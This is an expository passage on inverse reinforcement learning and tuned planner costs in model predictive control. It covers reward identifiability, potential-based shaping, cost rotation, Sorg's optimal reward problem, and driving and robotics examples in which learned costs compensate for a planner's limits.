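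The control theorist Rudolf Kalman posed this inverse problem in 1964: given a control law, find every cost for which that law is optimal. He worked it out for linear systems with a single control and a quadratic cost. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell brought the question to machine learning in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), where they characterised all the rewards that make a given policy optimal. A reward is a cost with its sign reversed. In their main case the reward depends only on the state, and $V(s)$ is the total discounted reward that the demonstrator collects from state $s$ onwards. Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of lecture slides, derives their condition. A reward fits the policy $\pi$ exactly when, in every state $s$ and for every action $a$,

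$$\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,\pi(s))\,V(s')\;\ge\;\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V(s'),$$

where $P$ gives the probability of each next state $s'$. In words, no other action leads to a better future on average.

A reward of zero everywhere passes this test, because $V$ is then also zero and the two sides are equal. The all-zero cost makes every plan equally good, so it fits both expert driving and a car going round in circles. Ng and Russell avoided it by choosing, among the rewards that fit, the one that best separates the observed policy from the alternatives, as Cao, Cohen and Szpruch recount in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021). That is a reasonable way to settle on one reward, but nothing in the data supports the choice, since the demonstrator may have been close to indifferent between the policies.

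### Changes that leave the best plan best

Leaving out the all-zero cost still leaves a great many others. The simplest change is positive scaling, such as doubling every charge.

Potential-based shaping is less obvious. Choose any function $\Phi$ of the state, called a potential, and add $\Phi(x_k)-\gamma\,\Phi(x_{k+1})$ to the cost of each step, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. Over a plan of $N$ steps, the additions come to

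$$\sum_{k=0}^{N-1}\gamma^k\big[\Phi(x_k)-\gamma\,\Phi(x_{k+1})\big]=\Phi(x_0)-\gamma\Phi(x_1)+\gamma\Phi(x_1)-\gamma^2\Phi(x_2)+\dots=\Phi(x_0)-\gamma^N\Phi(x_N).$$

All the terms between the first and last cancel. The first term depends only on the current state, which no plan can change. The last term vanishes if the horizon is infinite, $\gamma$ is below 1 and $\Phi$ is bounded. With a finite horizon, adding $\Phi(x_N)$ to the terminal cost cancels the last term. Without that correction, it acts as an additional terminal cost, which matters a good deal for planners that look only a few steps ahead.

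Height above sea level is an example. Suppose a delivery firm charges its drivers for each metre climbed and refunds the same amount for each metre descended. All routes from the same depot to the same customer then incur the same net surcharge, however hilly they are, so the firm's cheapest route stays the same. But someone who studied only the cost of single steps would conclude that the firm wants drivers to avoid hills.

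A designer can also raise the cost of actions the planner never chooses. Tripling the kerb-side penalty did this for the delivery van on a clear road.

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, put all of these changes into one definition. A new cost $\ell'$ keeps the same best actions if there is a function $\Psi$ of the state such that

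$$\ell'(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[\Psi(s')\big]\;\ge\;\Psi(s),$$

with equality exactly when $a$ was a best action under the old cost. $\Psi$ is then the lowest total cost from each state onwards under the new cost. To build such a cost, choose any $\Psi$, charge each best action whatever makes the two sides equal, and charge every other action anything more. Skalse and colleagues proved that no other changes are possible if the demonstrator takes each of its best actions at least sometimes. An action it never takes must then be worse than the ones it does take, which excludes the all-zero cost unless the demonstrator uses every action.

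### One policy and a whole line of costs

A small example makes the size of this freedom visible. Let $s$ be a vehicle's distance from the centre of its lane and $a$ the sideways correction it makes at each step, so that $s$ moves to $s+a$. The observed policy is $a=-0.5s$, which removes half of the error each time. The numbers come from a linear example by Gros and Zanon (2019), in *Data-driven Economic NMPC using Reinforcement Learning*. Assume a stage cost of the form

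$$T s^2+2N s a+2a^2 .$$

$N$ is here a weight on the product of state and action, not the horizon. The weight on $a^2$ is fixed at 2 to set the scale. Let $Ss^2$ be the lowest total cost from state $s$ onwards. Taking action $a$ now and acting optimally afterwards then costs

$$T s^2+2N s a+2a^2+S(s+a)^2 ,$$

which is lowest at $a=-\frac{N+S}{2+S}\,s$. This matches the observed policy if $N=1-0.5S$. The lowest value must also equal $Ss^2$, which requires $T=0.5+0.25S$. Every $S\ge0$ therefore gives a different cost and the same policy. The table below lists three of them, along with the policies they would produce, over an unlimited horizon, if the setting changed.

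| $S$ | Stage cost | As observed | Steering at half strength | Each step counts half as much as the one before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $2(a+0.5s)^2$ | $-0.5s$ | $-0.50s$ | $-0.50s$ |
| 2 | $s^2+2a^2$ | $-0.5s$ | $-0.59s$ | $-0.28s$ |
| 4 | $1.5s^2-2sa+2a^2$ | $-0.5s$ | $-0.64s$ | $-0.13s$ |

The middle row is an ordinary regulator, which penalises being off-centre and steering. The top row penalises only departures from the observed action. Under it, a vehicle one metre off the centre has zero cost if it steers half a metre back, so this cost does not favour the centre. It is the copying construction $\lVert u_0-\pi(s)\rVert^2$ again, but here it belongs to the same family as a sensible cost. In the bottom row, the term $-2sa$ even lowers the cost of steering further from the centre, because it is negative when $s$ and $a$ have the same sign.

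Rearranging the stage cost explains why they all agree:

$$T s^2+2N s a+2a^2=(2+S)\big(a+\tfrac12 s\big)^2+\big[S s^2-S(s+a)^2\big].$$

The square penalises any departure from the observed policy. The bracket is potential-based shaping with $\Phi(s)=Ss^2$. If the planner adds a terminal cost of $Ss^2$, the brackets and the terminal cost sum to a constant over the whole plan, so $a=-0.5s$ is optimal at any horizon. With an endless horizon and no terminal cost, $a=-0.5s$ is optimal only for $S$ below 6. At $S=6$ the stage cost becomes $2(a-s)^2$, and a vehicle can keep it at zero by doubling its error at every step, so the planner also needs the terminal cost or a requirement that the vehicle settle.

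Engineers seldom include a product of state and action in a cost. If they forbid it, $N$ is zero, so $S$ must be 2 and the only cost left is $s^2+2a^2$. The answer is unique only because the engineers restricted the form of the cost, since the data fit every row equally well. If the demonstrator was really minimising the cost in the bottom row, the engineers would still recover $s^2+2a^2$ and reproduce the behaviour perfectly. They would discover their mistake only when the setting changed, for example if the steering became weaker.

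Restricting the form of the cost can also rule out every cost that would explain the behaviour. If the cost may depend only on the state, steering adds nothing to it, and the best plan removes the whole error in one step. No such cost explains a vehicle that removes only half the error in each step. Cao and colleagues give the general condition for a one-dimensional linear system. Only certain policies fit a cost on the state alone, and each of those policies fits just one such cost.

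Control theorists still work on this linear-quadratic problem. The early studies assumed that the learner knows the feedback gain (the 0.5 above) exactly, and reduced the search for weights to matrix inequalities that a computer can solve. *Inverse Quadratic Optimal Control for Discrete-Time Linear Systems* (2018) starts instead from noisy observations of the motion or the controls. *Continuous-Time Inverse Quadratic Optimal Control Problem* (2018) leaves out the product terms because the simpler form has more practical meaning. It then describes every set of weights that fits a given feedback law and analyses when there is only one. So forbidding the product terms does not by itself guarantee a unique answer in larger systems. *Inverse Continuous-Time Linear Quadratic Regulator* (2025) continues the work on rebuilding the whole cost.

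### Cost rotation: shaping on purpose

The fact that many costs produce the same behaviour makes a cost hard to learn, but it is useful to an engineer who already knows the cost. In economic MPC, the cost may be lower during a temporary manoeuvre than at the point where the plant should settle, which makes it difficult to prove that the plant will settle. The standard proof needs a Lyapunov function, a quantity that falls at every step until the system is at rest. If every stage cost is positive away from the resting point, the total cost still to come can serve as that quantity. An economic cost may not meet this condition.

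Control engineers solve the problem with cost rotation. They replace the stage cost $\ell$ by

$$\bar\ell(x,u)=\ell(x,u)+\Phi(x)-\Phi\big(f(x,u)\big)$$

and add $\Phi$ to the terminal cost. This is potential-based shaping without a discount, and the same cancelling sum guarantees that the best plan does not change. The proof of stability works if some $\Phi$ satisfies

$$\ell(x,u)-\ell(x_e,u_e)+\Phi(x)-\Phi\big(f(x,u)\big)\;\ge\;\rho\big(\lVert x-x_e\rVert\big),$$

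where $x_e$ and $u_e$ are the cheapest state and action at which the system can rest, and $\rho$ is positive except at zero. Engineers call this condition strict dissipativity. Gros and Zanon cite proofs that it is sufficient for stability when $\Phi$ is bounded and the allowed states and actions form a closed, bounded set, and that under some further conditions it is also necessary.

In the steering example with $S=8$, the stage cost is $2.5s^2-6sa+2a^2$, which equals $-1.5$ when $s$ and $a$ are both 1. Rotating it with $\Phi(s)=-6s^2$ gives $2.5s^2+6sa+8a^2$, which is positive unless $s$ and $a$ are both zero. The terminal cost falls from $8s^2$ to $2s^2$. The $sa$ term originally rewarded steering away from the centre and now penalises it, but the best action is still $-0.5s$, so the vehicle would drive exactly as before.

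Gros and Zanon applied this device in reverse for learning. They used reinforcement learning to tune a planner's stage cost while keeping it positive, since a positive stage cost guarantees stability at least within the prediction model. They also learned a separate cost on the current state, which doesn't affect the plan but lets the total match the total economic cost. They allowed the potential to depend on the action too, as long as it is lowest at the action the planner takes. This combines shaping with extra costs on actions the planner never chooses.

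They tested the method on a simulated evaporator, whose economic cost is a weighted sum of flows through the plant. Training reduced that cost by about 7% compared with an earlier tuning method, and the learned stage cost stayed positive throughout. When they undid the rotation to recover an approximation of the economic cost, the result was not positive everywhere. An engineer who inspected only the trained stage cost would see a penalty for leaving some target point, even though training had adjusted the planner to save money. The stage cost does affect the planner's choices, but it can be interpreted only together with the term that depends on the present state.

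### Which observations settle which parts of a cost

A cost can also be learned from data other than a perfect demonstrator's behaviour. Skalse and colleagues worked out what several kinds of data leave undetermined about the cost, assuming a finite number of states and actions, unlimited data, and a learner that knows how the data were generated. In the table, a noisy judge chooses according to the formula that Krupa and colleagues used, so mistakes are rarer when the difference in cost is larger. The table leaves out steps that can never happen, whose costs no kind of data can determine.

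| What the learner observes | What stays open | Enough to plan optimally in the same setting? |
|---|---|---|
| A perfect demonstrator that shows all its best actions | Any change that keeps the best actions best | Yes |
| A demonstrator with known randomness, whose costlier mistakes are rarer | Shaping, and moving charges between chance outcomes | Yes |
| The exact total cost of complete runs | Shaping with a potential of zero at every starting state | Yes |
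| A noisy judge's choices between complete runs | Shaping with equal potential at every starting state | Yes |
| A noisy judge's choices between pieces of runs | Nothing | Yes |
| A flawless judge's choices between pieces of runs | Scaling, and in some settings much more | Not always |

The noisy judge provides more information than the flawless one. If a noisy judge prefers one run to another 73% of the time, the formula gives a difference in cost of 1. A flawless judge always prefers the better run, however small the difference, and so reveals only an order. For example, a flawless judge would rank three outcomes the same way whether they cost 1, 2 and 5 or 1, 2 and 2.1. But an even gamble between the best and the worst costs 3 on average in the first case and 1.55 in the second, so a planner offered a certain cost of 2 should accept it in the first case and take the gamble in the second.

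This advantage depends on the judge's mistakes following the formula exactly. It also depends on the judge comparing a run of one step with a run of no steps, which is how the method determines the cost of a single step. Few people could say how much they prefer a tenth of a second of driving to nothing.

The table also shows what it takes to learn a faithful cost. A perfect demonstrator is not enough, because it shows only which runs are best, and the runs it never takes could be slightly worse or disastrous. Choices between complete runs work better, because the shaping they leave undetermined shifts the cost of every run by the same amount, which preserves their order. A demonstrator whose randomness is known is nearly as good if the outcome of each action is certain, because its mistakes show how bad the alternatives are. The remaining ambiguity can then change only how runs from different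 starting states compare.

Whether an ambiguity matters depends on what the inferred cost is used for. Skalse and colleagues call an ambiguity harmless if every cost that fits the data gives the same result in that use, and by this standard most of the data they consider are enough to compute an optimal policy in the same setting. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) write that the inferred reward needs to match a demonstrator's true intentions if the goal is to learn those intentions, but not if the goal is to imitate the demonstrator. They expect that nobody will ever fully remove the ambiguity, except perhaps in very narrow domains.

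A learned cost that fits the demonstrations can be badly wrong when the probabilities of outcomes change. Suppose an action leads to outcome A or B with equal probability, and the true cost is 1 either way. The demonstrator's behaviour reveals only the average cost, so a learned cost of 11 for A and $-9$ for B fits just as well. If A's probability rises to 60%, the true average is still 1, but the learned average is 3, and other costs that fit the original behaviour could make it any number. Skalse and colleagues proved that, for costs that depend on the resulting state, the learned average can take any value wherever the new probabilities differ from the old ones. This holds whether the demonstrator acts optimally or makes random errors.

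The planners in this subject mostly predict a single outcome for each action and compute the cost from the current state and action. Skalse and colleagues note that costs of this form can't be shifted between chance outcomes, so that part of the ambiguity disappears. Shaping remains fully possible because the prediction model gives the next state from the current state and action, but the shaping term then depends on the old model. If the demonstrator's potential used the actual next state, it would cancel under any model. The bracket in the steering example contains $(s+a)^2$, and $s+a$ is the next state only while steering works at full strength. At half strength the terms no longer cancel, and the three costs, which until then produced the same behaviour, give three different policies.

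### Watching the same cost in two settings

That disagreement could also help identify the cost. If the learner could watch the demonstrator steer at half strength, a command of $-0.59s$ would single out the middle row. Cao and colleagues proved a theorem based on this idea. They were interested in prediction under changed conditions, and cite the economist Robert Lucas's 1976 argument that patterns in people's past decisions can break down when policy changes, because people then decide differently.

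Their demonstrator is random in a specific way. It trades off its cost against the unpredictability of its own choices, with a weight $\eta$, so that cheaper actions are likelier but every action has some chance. For any policy $\pi$ of this kind, and for *any* function $V$ of the state, they proved that exactly one cost makes $\pi$ optimal with $V$ as the lowest total from each state:

$$\ell(s,a)=-\eta\log\pi(a\mid s)+V(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V(s').$$

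The first term penalises unlikely actions, and the rest is shaping with $V$ as the potential. The steering cost split into the same two parts. Behaviour completely determines the first part but provides no information about $V$.

With 10 states and 5 actions, a cost has 50 unknown numbers. The probabilities of the five actions in a state add up to 1, so the policy supplies only 4 independent numbers per state, or 40 in all. That leaves 10 of the cost's numbers undetermined, one for each state, as *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) confirms.

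An algorithm that returns a single cost has to choose $V$. Cao and colleagues argue that many methods based on maximum entropy implicitly treat $V$ as constant, as if the demonstrator cared only about the present step. They examined one of these methods, guided cost learning, and found that it can fit the data perfectly by returning the demonstrator's advantage if it may use a different cost at each time step. The advantage measures how an action compares with the demonstrator's usual behaviour once all later consequences are included. Such a cost is close to the top row of the steering table. It penalises departures from what the demonstrator did, but no longer shows the reasons for doing it separately.

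For the two-setting theorem, suppose that two demonstrators share one cost but differ in their discount factors ($\gamma$ and $\tilde\gamma$), in the transition probabilities they face ($P$ and $\tilde P$), or in both. The pair must be "value-distinguishing". This means that if two functions $w$ and $\tilde w$ satisfy

$$w(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,w(s')=\tilde w(s)-\tilde\gamma\sum_{s'}\tilde P(s'\mid s,a)\,\tilde w(s')$$

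for every state and action, at least one of them is constant. The two policies then determine the cost up to an added constant, unless no single cost fits both. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a helpful reading of the condition: it fails when shaping in one setting can produce the same change to the cost as shaping in the other. Two identical settings obviously fail. In general there is one equation for each pair of state and action and only two unknowns for each state, so the condition should hold if the actions have varied enough effects.

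Cao and colleagues tested this on a random problem with 10 states and 5 actions. The learner was first given one demonstrator with a discount factor of 0.95. It reproduced the policy almost perfectly from six different starting guesses but got the reward wrong. When they added a second demonstrator with a discount factor of 0.25, the learner recovered the true reward up to a constant, with errors about ten times smaller. It had exact policies and exact transition probabilities in both cases, so a lack of data cannot explain the first failure.

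For one-dimensional linear systems with quadratic costs, any two different discount factors are enough to tell the costs apart. The last column of the steering table shows why. A demonstrator that minimises $s^2+2a^2$ corrects less when later steps count for less, because steering raises its cost now and lowers it later. One that minimises $2(a+0.5s)^2$ can't lower its later costs by steering more now, so it still corrects half of the error.

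A single setting can also be enough if the learner sees how the demonstrator's choices change as a fixed deadline approaches. Cao and colleagues, extending work by Kim and colleagues (2021), require that the cost be the same at every step, that the learner know the terminal cost, and that the demonstrator can reach every state and vary how long it spends in each. Suppose the terminal cost in the steering example is zero. At the last step, minimising $s^2+2a^2$ gives no correction, because no later step could benefit from one, whereas minimising $2(a+0.5s)^2$ gives the usual $-0.5s$. An MPC planner computes such a final action each time it plans, but an observer on the road never sees it.

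These results are hard to apply in practice because the learner must know how random the demonstrator is, how it discounts the future and what each action leads to. Cao and colleagues warn that if the two settings are nearly alike, small errors in the estimated policies can become large errors in the cost. Amin and Singh (2016) did not require a random demonstrator, but they did require several suitably chosen settings and a reward that depends only on the state, and they recovered that reward only up to scaling and a constant. According to Skalse and Abate, Metelli and colleagues (2023) extended the theory to constrained settings and worked out how much data it requires.

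The hardest condition to check is that the demonstrator has the same cost in both settings. A person who drives gently on ice and briskly on a dry road may have the same cost under different physics, or may care more about comfort when the road is frightening. If the person's cost has changed, there may be no single cost that fits both policies, which would reveal the problem. But a single cost may also fit both policies even though the person never had it.

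## Costs that make up for a limited planner

The results on inferring a cost mostly assumed a demonstrator that plans well. A machine's planner looks only a few steps ahead, examines a small share of the possible plans, and often has incomplete information about its surroundings. Training can improve such a planner's behaviour by changing the cost to offset one of these limits. This kind of change, called a compensation, improves the machine's performance but does not reflect a preference about outcomes.

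People may also have motivations that compensate for their limitations. Sorg (2011), in *The Optimal Reward Problem*, cites an argument by the economists Larry Samuelson and Jeroen Swinkels that evolution gave people a general fear of snakes because they are bad at telling snakes apart and could die testing their knowledge. This would explain why many people stay afraid even after hearing that a particular snake is harmless. The fear makes up for poor information, but it is a bad guide to how dangerous any one snake is.

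### The optimal reward problem

Sorg states the designer's task as an optimisation. The agent $G$ has fixed limits, such as its planning depth or its memory, and acts in an environment $M$. The designer may give it any reward $R$ from a set $\mathcal R$ and wants

$$R^*=\arg\max_{R\in\mathcal R}\;\mathbb E\big[\,U_O(h)\;\big|\;h\sim M\langle G(R)\rangle\,\big],$$

where $h$ is the run that results when the agent pursues $R$, and $U_O(h)$ is that run's score on the designer's own reward. This is the optimal reward problem. The outer loss of Jain and colleagues' simulated car is the same problem with costs in place of rewards.

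As long as $\mathcal R$ includes the designer's reward, the solution is a reward that scores at least as well, but it may rank outcomes quite differently from the designer.

In one of Sorg's experiments, the best reward found for an agent reversed the designer's ranking of two outcomes. The simulated agent could eat worms, worth 0.04 each to the designer, or carry a worm to a pond and eat a fish, worth 1. This agent learned by trial and error instead of planning, and it was limited by time because it needed about 12,000 steps to learn to fish. With a lifetime between 12,000 and 25,000 steps, it could learn to fish but had too little time left to benefit, and the best reward found was high for eating worms and negative for eating fish. From 26,000 steps on, the best reward was positive for eating fish and negative for eating worms. It penalized eating worms, even though the designer valued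 them slightly, because an agent that ate its bait on the way to the pond never learned to fish.

### A bird that cannot see its food

Sorg and colleagues found equally misleading rewards in planning agents. They used a version of the three-corridor grid in which a simulated bird looks for worms. In one experiment, the bird could see the worm only when standing on it. It could plan as far ahead as it liked, but it treated its present view as the complete state of the world, so it had no record of which corridors it had just found empty. The researchers searched over rewards of the form

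$$R=\beta_E\,\phi_E+\beta_c\Big(1-\frac1c\Big),$$

where $\phi_E$ is 1 just after the bird eats and 0 otherwise, and $c$ is the number of steps since the bird last took the same action in the same situation. The second term pays the bird for doing things it hasn't done recently. The designer cared only about eating, which corresponds to $\beta_E=1$ and $\beta_c=0$.

| Agent | Worms per step | Worms in 200,000 steps |
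|---|---|---|
| Planner with the designer's reward | 0.0000086 | about 2 |
| Random movement | 0.0060 | about 1,200 |
| Planner with the best reward found | 0.0745 | about 14,900 |
| Unbounded planner that tracks where it has looked | 0.1153 | about 23,100 |

The bird given the designer's own reward did far worse than one that moved at random. Its model predicted worms in places where it had found them before, and it had no memory of recent visits, so it kept returning to the same empty spot.

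The best reward had a weight of 0.989 on the recency term and only 0.147 on eating. At 0.0745 worms per step, eating supplied about 0.011 units of reward per step, while the recency term could supply nearly 0.99. A reader of those weights would think the designer wanted the bird to keep moving and hardly cared whether it ate. Sorg explains that the recency weight had to be large both to make the bird explore and to outweigh the model's false predictions of food nearby.

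Another experiment let the bird see the worm again but limited its planning depth. In this version of the grid, the bird sometimes had to look eight steps ahead to find the reward for eating. Sorg and colleagues searched for the best weights on the same two terms at every depth from 0 to 9. At depth 0 the bird acted randomly whatever its reward, so tuning the weights couldn't help. At depth 8 and above, the designer's reward already produced the best possible behaviour. Tuning helped at the depths in between, in some cases as much as planning two steps further would have.

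They conjectured that an agent without limits gains nothing from a separate reward, and Sorg's thesis later explained why. Such an agent already achieves the highest expected score on the designer's reward when given that reward, so no other reward can raise its score.

### What a terminal cost can repair

Engineers can compensate for a short horizon by adding a terminal cost. In game-playing software this is called a leaf evaluation, because it scores the positions at the tips, or leaves, of a search tree. If the terminal cost could make up for all of the planner's limits, the stage cost could stay exactly as the designers wrote it. In *Optimal Rewards versus Leaf-Evaluation Heuristics in Planning Agents*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis worked out when this is possible.

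They first showed that a leaf evaluation $V$ is equivalent to potential-based shaping with $-V$ as the potential. The discounted shaping terms along a plan sum to $\gamma^N V(x_N)-V(x_0)$, and $V(x_0)$ is the same for every plan, so the planner chooses as if $V$ were its terminal cost.

Because of this cancelling, shaping makes the same adjustment to any two plans of equal length that start and end in the same states. For example, a car may have the same position and speed two seconds later whether it steers around a pothole or drives through it. A leaf evaluation then cannot change how the planner compares the two plans, but a change to the stage cost can.

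This restriction is harmless if the planner's only fault is its limited horizon, because an exact terminal cost makes up for the missing steps. But many planners also take shortcuts inside the search tree, and Sorg and colleagues studied two of them.

Sparse Sampling estimates the value of an action from a few randomly drawn outcomes. Suppose two actions each cost 0 or 1 with equal probability, so both cost 0.5 on average. A planner that draws one outcome for each and keeps the lower number will estimate a cost of 0.25 on average. This optimistic error can occur at every level of the tree, so deeper trees contain more of it. UCT, an algorithm common in game-playing programs, samples whole sequences of moves and averages their results. Its early sequences include many bad moves, which can make a good route look dangerous. Both errors arise along the path, so an adjustment that depends only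 on the final state cannot isolate them.

Sorg and colleagues tested this on small mazes with eight pits. Some agents tuned a separate reward for every possible move, and others tuned only the values at the leaves of the search tree. The agents that tuned rewards for every move came close to the best possible behaviour at every search depth tested. Tuning leaf values helped less, and the benefit shrank as the tree grew deeper. Even with the exact future value at the leaves, a Sparse Sampling planner did better looking one step ahead than three.

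Sorg repeated the comparison on the board game Othello, using the same 64 board features for both methods. General rewards were no better than leaf evaluations when the planner looked 2 moves ahead, but they were clearly better at 16. At 32 moves, the best results of the two methods were statistically indistinguishable, perhaps because 100 sampled sequences were too few for such long games and the errors had grown too large for either method to correct.

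Where a correction goes affects how readable the cost is. The terminal cost can hold corrections for the limited horizon, since it already represents the future the planner doesn't see. But corrections for faults in the search often have to go into the stage cost, where they mix with the penalties the designers chose and look just like them.

### Three driving scenarios

Jain and colleagues found such corrections in three driving scenarios. The table lists each limit of the planner, how the search changed the cost, and what a reader might conclude from the weights. The last column shows how much lower the designer's cost was over the whole drive than with a planner that minimised that cost directly.

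| Limit of the planner | Change in the tuned cost | Tempting but wrong conclusion | Fall in designer's cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| It plans 5 steps of a 15-step drive | New penalty for staying in the centre of the lane | The designers want the car to drive off-centre | 86% |
| It finds only plans close to its starting guess | Lower collision penalty, higher penalty for being far from the right lane | The designers would risk a crash to reach the lane | 24% |
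| It ignores its own ability to replan | Lower lane-line penalty, higher penalty for driving slowly | The designers care more about speed than about keeping in lane | 49% |

In the first scenario, there is a slow car ahead. Invented figures can illustrate how the lane-centre penalty helps. Suppose changing lanes costs 6 and staying behind the slow car costs 1 per step in lost speed. Over all 15 steps, staying costs 15, so the car should change lanes. But the planner looks only 5 steps ahead, over which staying costs 5, so the car stays. A lane-centre penalty of 0.5 per step for staying raises that total to 7.5, and the car changes lanes.

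In principle, a terminal cost alone could make up for the planner's short horizon. Jain and colleagues learned one and added it to the designer's cost, which reduced the cost of the drive by 60%. The tuned cost without a terminal cost reduced it by 86%, and the two together reduced it by 80%. They call the two methods complementary, and adding the tuned cost to an imperfect terminal cost evidently did help, but there is no sign that adding the terminal cost to the tuned cost did. The two may have overcorrected when combined, since both make up for the same short horizon.

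In the second scenario, the car should slow down and merge into the right lane behind a neighbouring car, but its planner never found that plan. The planner improves its plan by small changes that each reduce the total cost. The plans between staying in lane and merging safely merge too early and would hit the other car. Suppose each small change towards merging lowers the lane cost by 1 but at first raises the collision cost by 2. The total rises, so the search stops immediately. If training halves the collision penalty and raises the lane penalty by 50%, the same change lowers the total by 0.5. The search can then pass through the colliding plans, which the car never drives, and reach the safe one.

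But the planner would still use the lower collision penalty in any other traffic, including situations where the lowest-cost plan really does pass too close to someone. Starting the search from several different plans might have solved the problem without changing the penalty.

The third scenario places the car astride a lane line, behind a slow car that is also between lanes and will soon move into one of them. The planner considers both lanes equally likely. It has to choose one complete sequence of actions now, although the real car will see which lane the driver takes and can then plan again. If $\varphi$ stands for the other driver's choice, the planner computes the first of these two quantities when it should compute the second:

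$$\min_{u_0,u_1,\dots}\mathbb E_\varphi\big[J(u,\varphi)\big]\qquad\text{and}\qquad \min_{u_0}\mathbb E_\varphi\Big[\min_{u_1,u_2,\dots}J(u,\varphi)\Big].$$

Suppose waiting on the line at full speed costs 3, slowing down now costs 8, and ending up in the occupied lane costs 20. The planner calculates the cost of waiting and then going left as $3+\tfrac12\cdot20=13$, so it slows down. The true cost of waiting is only 3, because the car will take whichever lane is free. If training lowers the cost of being on the line to 1 and raises the cost of slowing to 12, the planner's total for waiting falls to 11 and the car waits. With its tuned cost, Jain and colleagues' car did the same, keeping its speed and staying on the line until the other driver moved, then taking the free lane.

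They also tested these costs from new starting positions and speeds. In the first two scenarios, a cost tuned on a single start still beat the designer's cost on 24 new ones. In the third, costs tuned on fewer than five starts often led to worse driving than the designer's cost, and the improvement became consistent only with more than five. A team that measured a 49% improvement on the one start it used for tuning would not have known that the cost could do worse on others. All the new starts were variations on the same three traffic situations, so the tests can't show what a lane-centre penalty does on an empty road.

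### Larger bodies, same short horizons

Researchers have since tuned costs for much more complicated systems. In *Motion Control of High-Dimensional Musculoskeletal Systems with Hierarchical Model-Based Planning*, Wei, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) controlled a simulated human body with 700 muscles. Their planner planned 0.3 seconds ahead and tried 64 target postures per round. To make the body kick a football, they used Bayesian optimization to adjust the weights on the position errors of different body parts, and judged each attempt by how closely the body followed a reference kick. A hundred attempts took about five hours and improved the kick substantially.

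The planner used the simulator's exact physics, so the new weights can't have been making up for a wrong prediction model. The short horizon, the small number of candidate postures, and the delay from planning while the body is already moving are more likely explanations. A large weight on the knee, for example, might then mean that the planner tends to neglect the knee, not that the designers consider it especially important.

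The simulated humanoid in *Cost-Matching Model Predictive Control for Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Humanoid Locomotion* (2026) is an interesting exception to the usual training method, because its outer loss compares the tuned cost with the designer's cost directly. For each recorded stretch of walking, training reduces

$$\big(Q_\theta^{\text{MPC}}-Q^{\text{meas}}\big)^2,$$

where $Q_\theta^{\text{MPC}}$ is the planner's total cost for the recorded actions, including its terminal cost, and $Q^{\text{meas}}$ is the discounted cost that the robot really incurred from then until the end of the run. A tuned cost that drifts away from the designer's cost therefore raises the loss, unless the drift improves the forecast.

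The weights in the terminal cost still rose strongly, which the researchers interpret as making up for the short horizon. Penalties on joint torque also rose, while those on the path of the swinging foot fell slightly. After a series of pushes, the robot settled in an average of 0.037 seconds instead of 0.053 over six trials, about 31% faster. Most other measures improved by 1% to 7%, and one became slightly worse.

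The researchers suggest that tracking the foot more loosely leaves the planner freer to keep the whole body balanced. Without that explanation, a reader might take the new weights as the designers' decision to reduce effort and accept less precise footwork. The explanation is plausible, but training also adjusted the prediction model, and the experiment did not separate the effects. A good match between the totals also doesn't establish what each weight means, because a torque weight that is too high can offset a foot-error weight that is too low.

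### Would stronger planners remove the need?

Compensation may well be a temporary problem. In the worm grid, it became unnecessary at a planning depth of eight, and faster solvers, such as the one Buo and colleagues wrote for graphics processors, make longer horizons practical.

Sorg's thesis describes what designers would gain from a stronger planner. At one extreme, a reward can specify only a goal, giving 1 when the agent reaches it and 0 otherwise, and leave the planner to work out how to get there. At the other extreme, it can prescribe every action, as in the copying construction. A weak planner needs a reward that contains much of the solution, but a stronger planner performs better with a plain goal, which is also much easier to read.

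But strengthening a planner in one respect is not enough. A longer horizon wouldn't have helped the car on the lane line, whose planner ignored its own future choices, or the bird that couldn't remember where it had looked. In the mazes, deeper search trees introduced new errors. Sorg and colleagues also expect a tuned reward to help most at some middle level of ability, since an agent that acts almost randomly can't make use of such a reward. Improving a very weak planner could therefore, at first, let training compensate more for the planner's limits. Eight steps were enough in a three-by-three grid, but no one knows how many would be enough for a car in city traffic.

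Even with a perfect planner, the learned cost might not match the designer's, because many other costs produce the same behaviour and training does not favour the designer's over them. The safest way to benefit from a stronger planner is to write the designer's cost into it and keep it fixed during training.

Upgrading the planner can make the driving worse if engineers keep the old tuned cost. In the invented lane-change example, suppose the car ahead is only slightly slow, so following it costs 0.2 per step. Over 15 steps this adds up to 3, less than the 6 for changing lanes, so the car should stay in its lane. With the extra charge of 0.5 per step, the old five-step planner puts the cost of staying at 3.5 and correctly stays. If engineers extend the horizon to 15 steps and keep the charge, the cost of staying rises to 10.5 and the car changes lanes needlessly. The charge was added to make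 up for a short horizon, which the planner no longer has.

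## Costs that make up for a wrong model

Extending the horizon is one upgrade that can make an old tuned cost harmful. Replacing the prediction model with a better one is another, because a cost tuned alongside a poor model may contain corrections for that model's errors. Sorg and colleagues proved that a detailed enough reward can make a planner reproduce any policy, however wrong its model. Gros and Zanon then proved a corresponding theorem for MPC, and many later methods for tuning planners rely on it.

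### A cost that cancels the model's errors

Write $C(s,a)$ for the designer's cost of one step and $s'$ for the state that really follows. Let $V^*(s)$ be the lowest total cost achievable from state $s$ in the real world, and $Q^*(s,a)$ the total if the machine takes action $a$ now and acts optimally afterwards:

$$Q^*(s,a)=C(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb E\big[V^*(s')\big],\qquad V^*(s)=\min_a Q^*(s,a).$$

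Now give the planner a wrong model, which predicts $\hat s'$ instead of $s'$. According to the theorem, the planner still chooses the best real action if its terminal cost is $V^*$ and its stage cost is

$$\hat\ell(s,a)=Q^*(s,a)-\gamma\,\mathbb E\big[V^*(\hat s')\big].$$

This holds at any horizon, and also when the real system is random and the model is not. Substituting the definition of $Q^*$ shows how the new cost differs from the designer's:

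$$\hat\ell(s,a)=C(s,a)+\gamma\Big(\mathbb E\big[V^*(s')\big]-\mathbb E\big[V^*(\hat s')\big]\Big).$$

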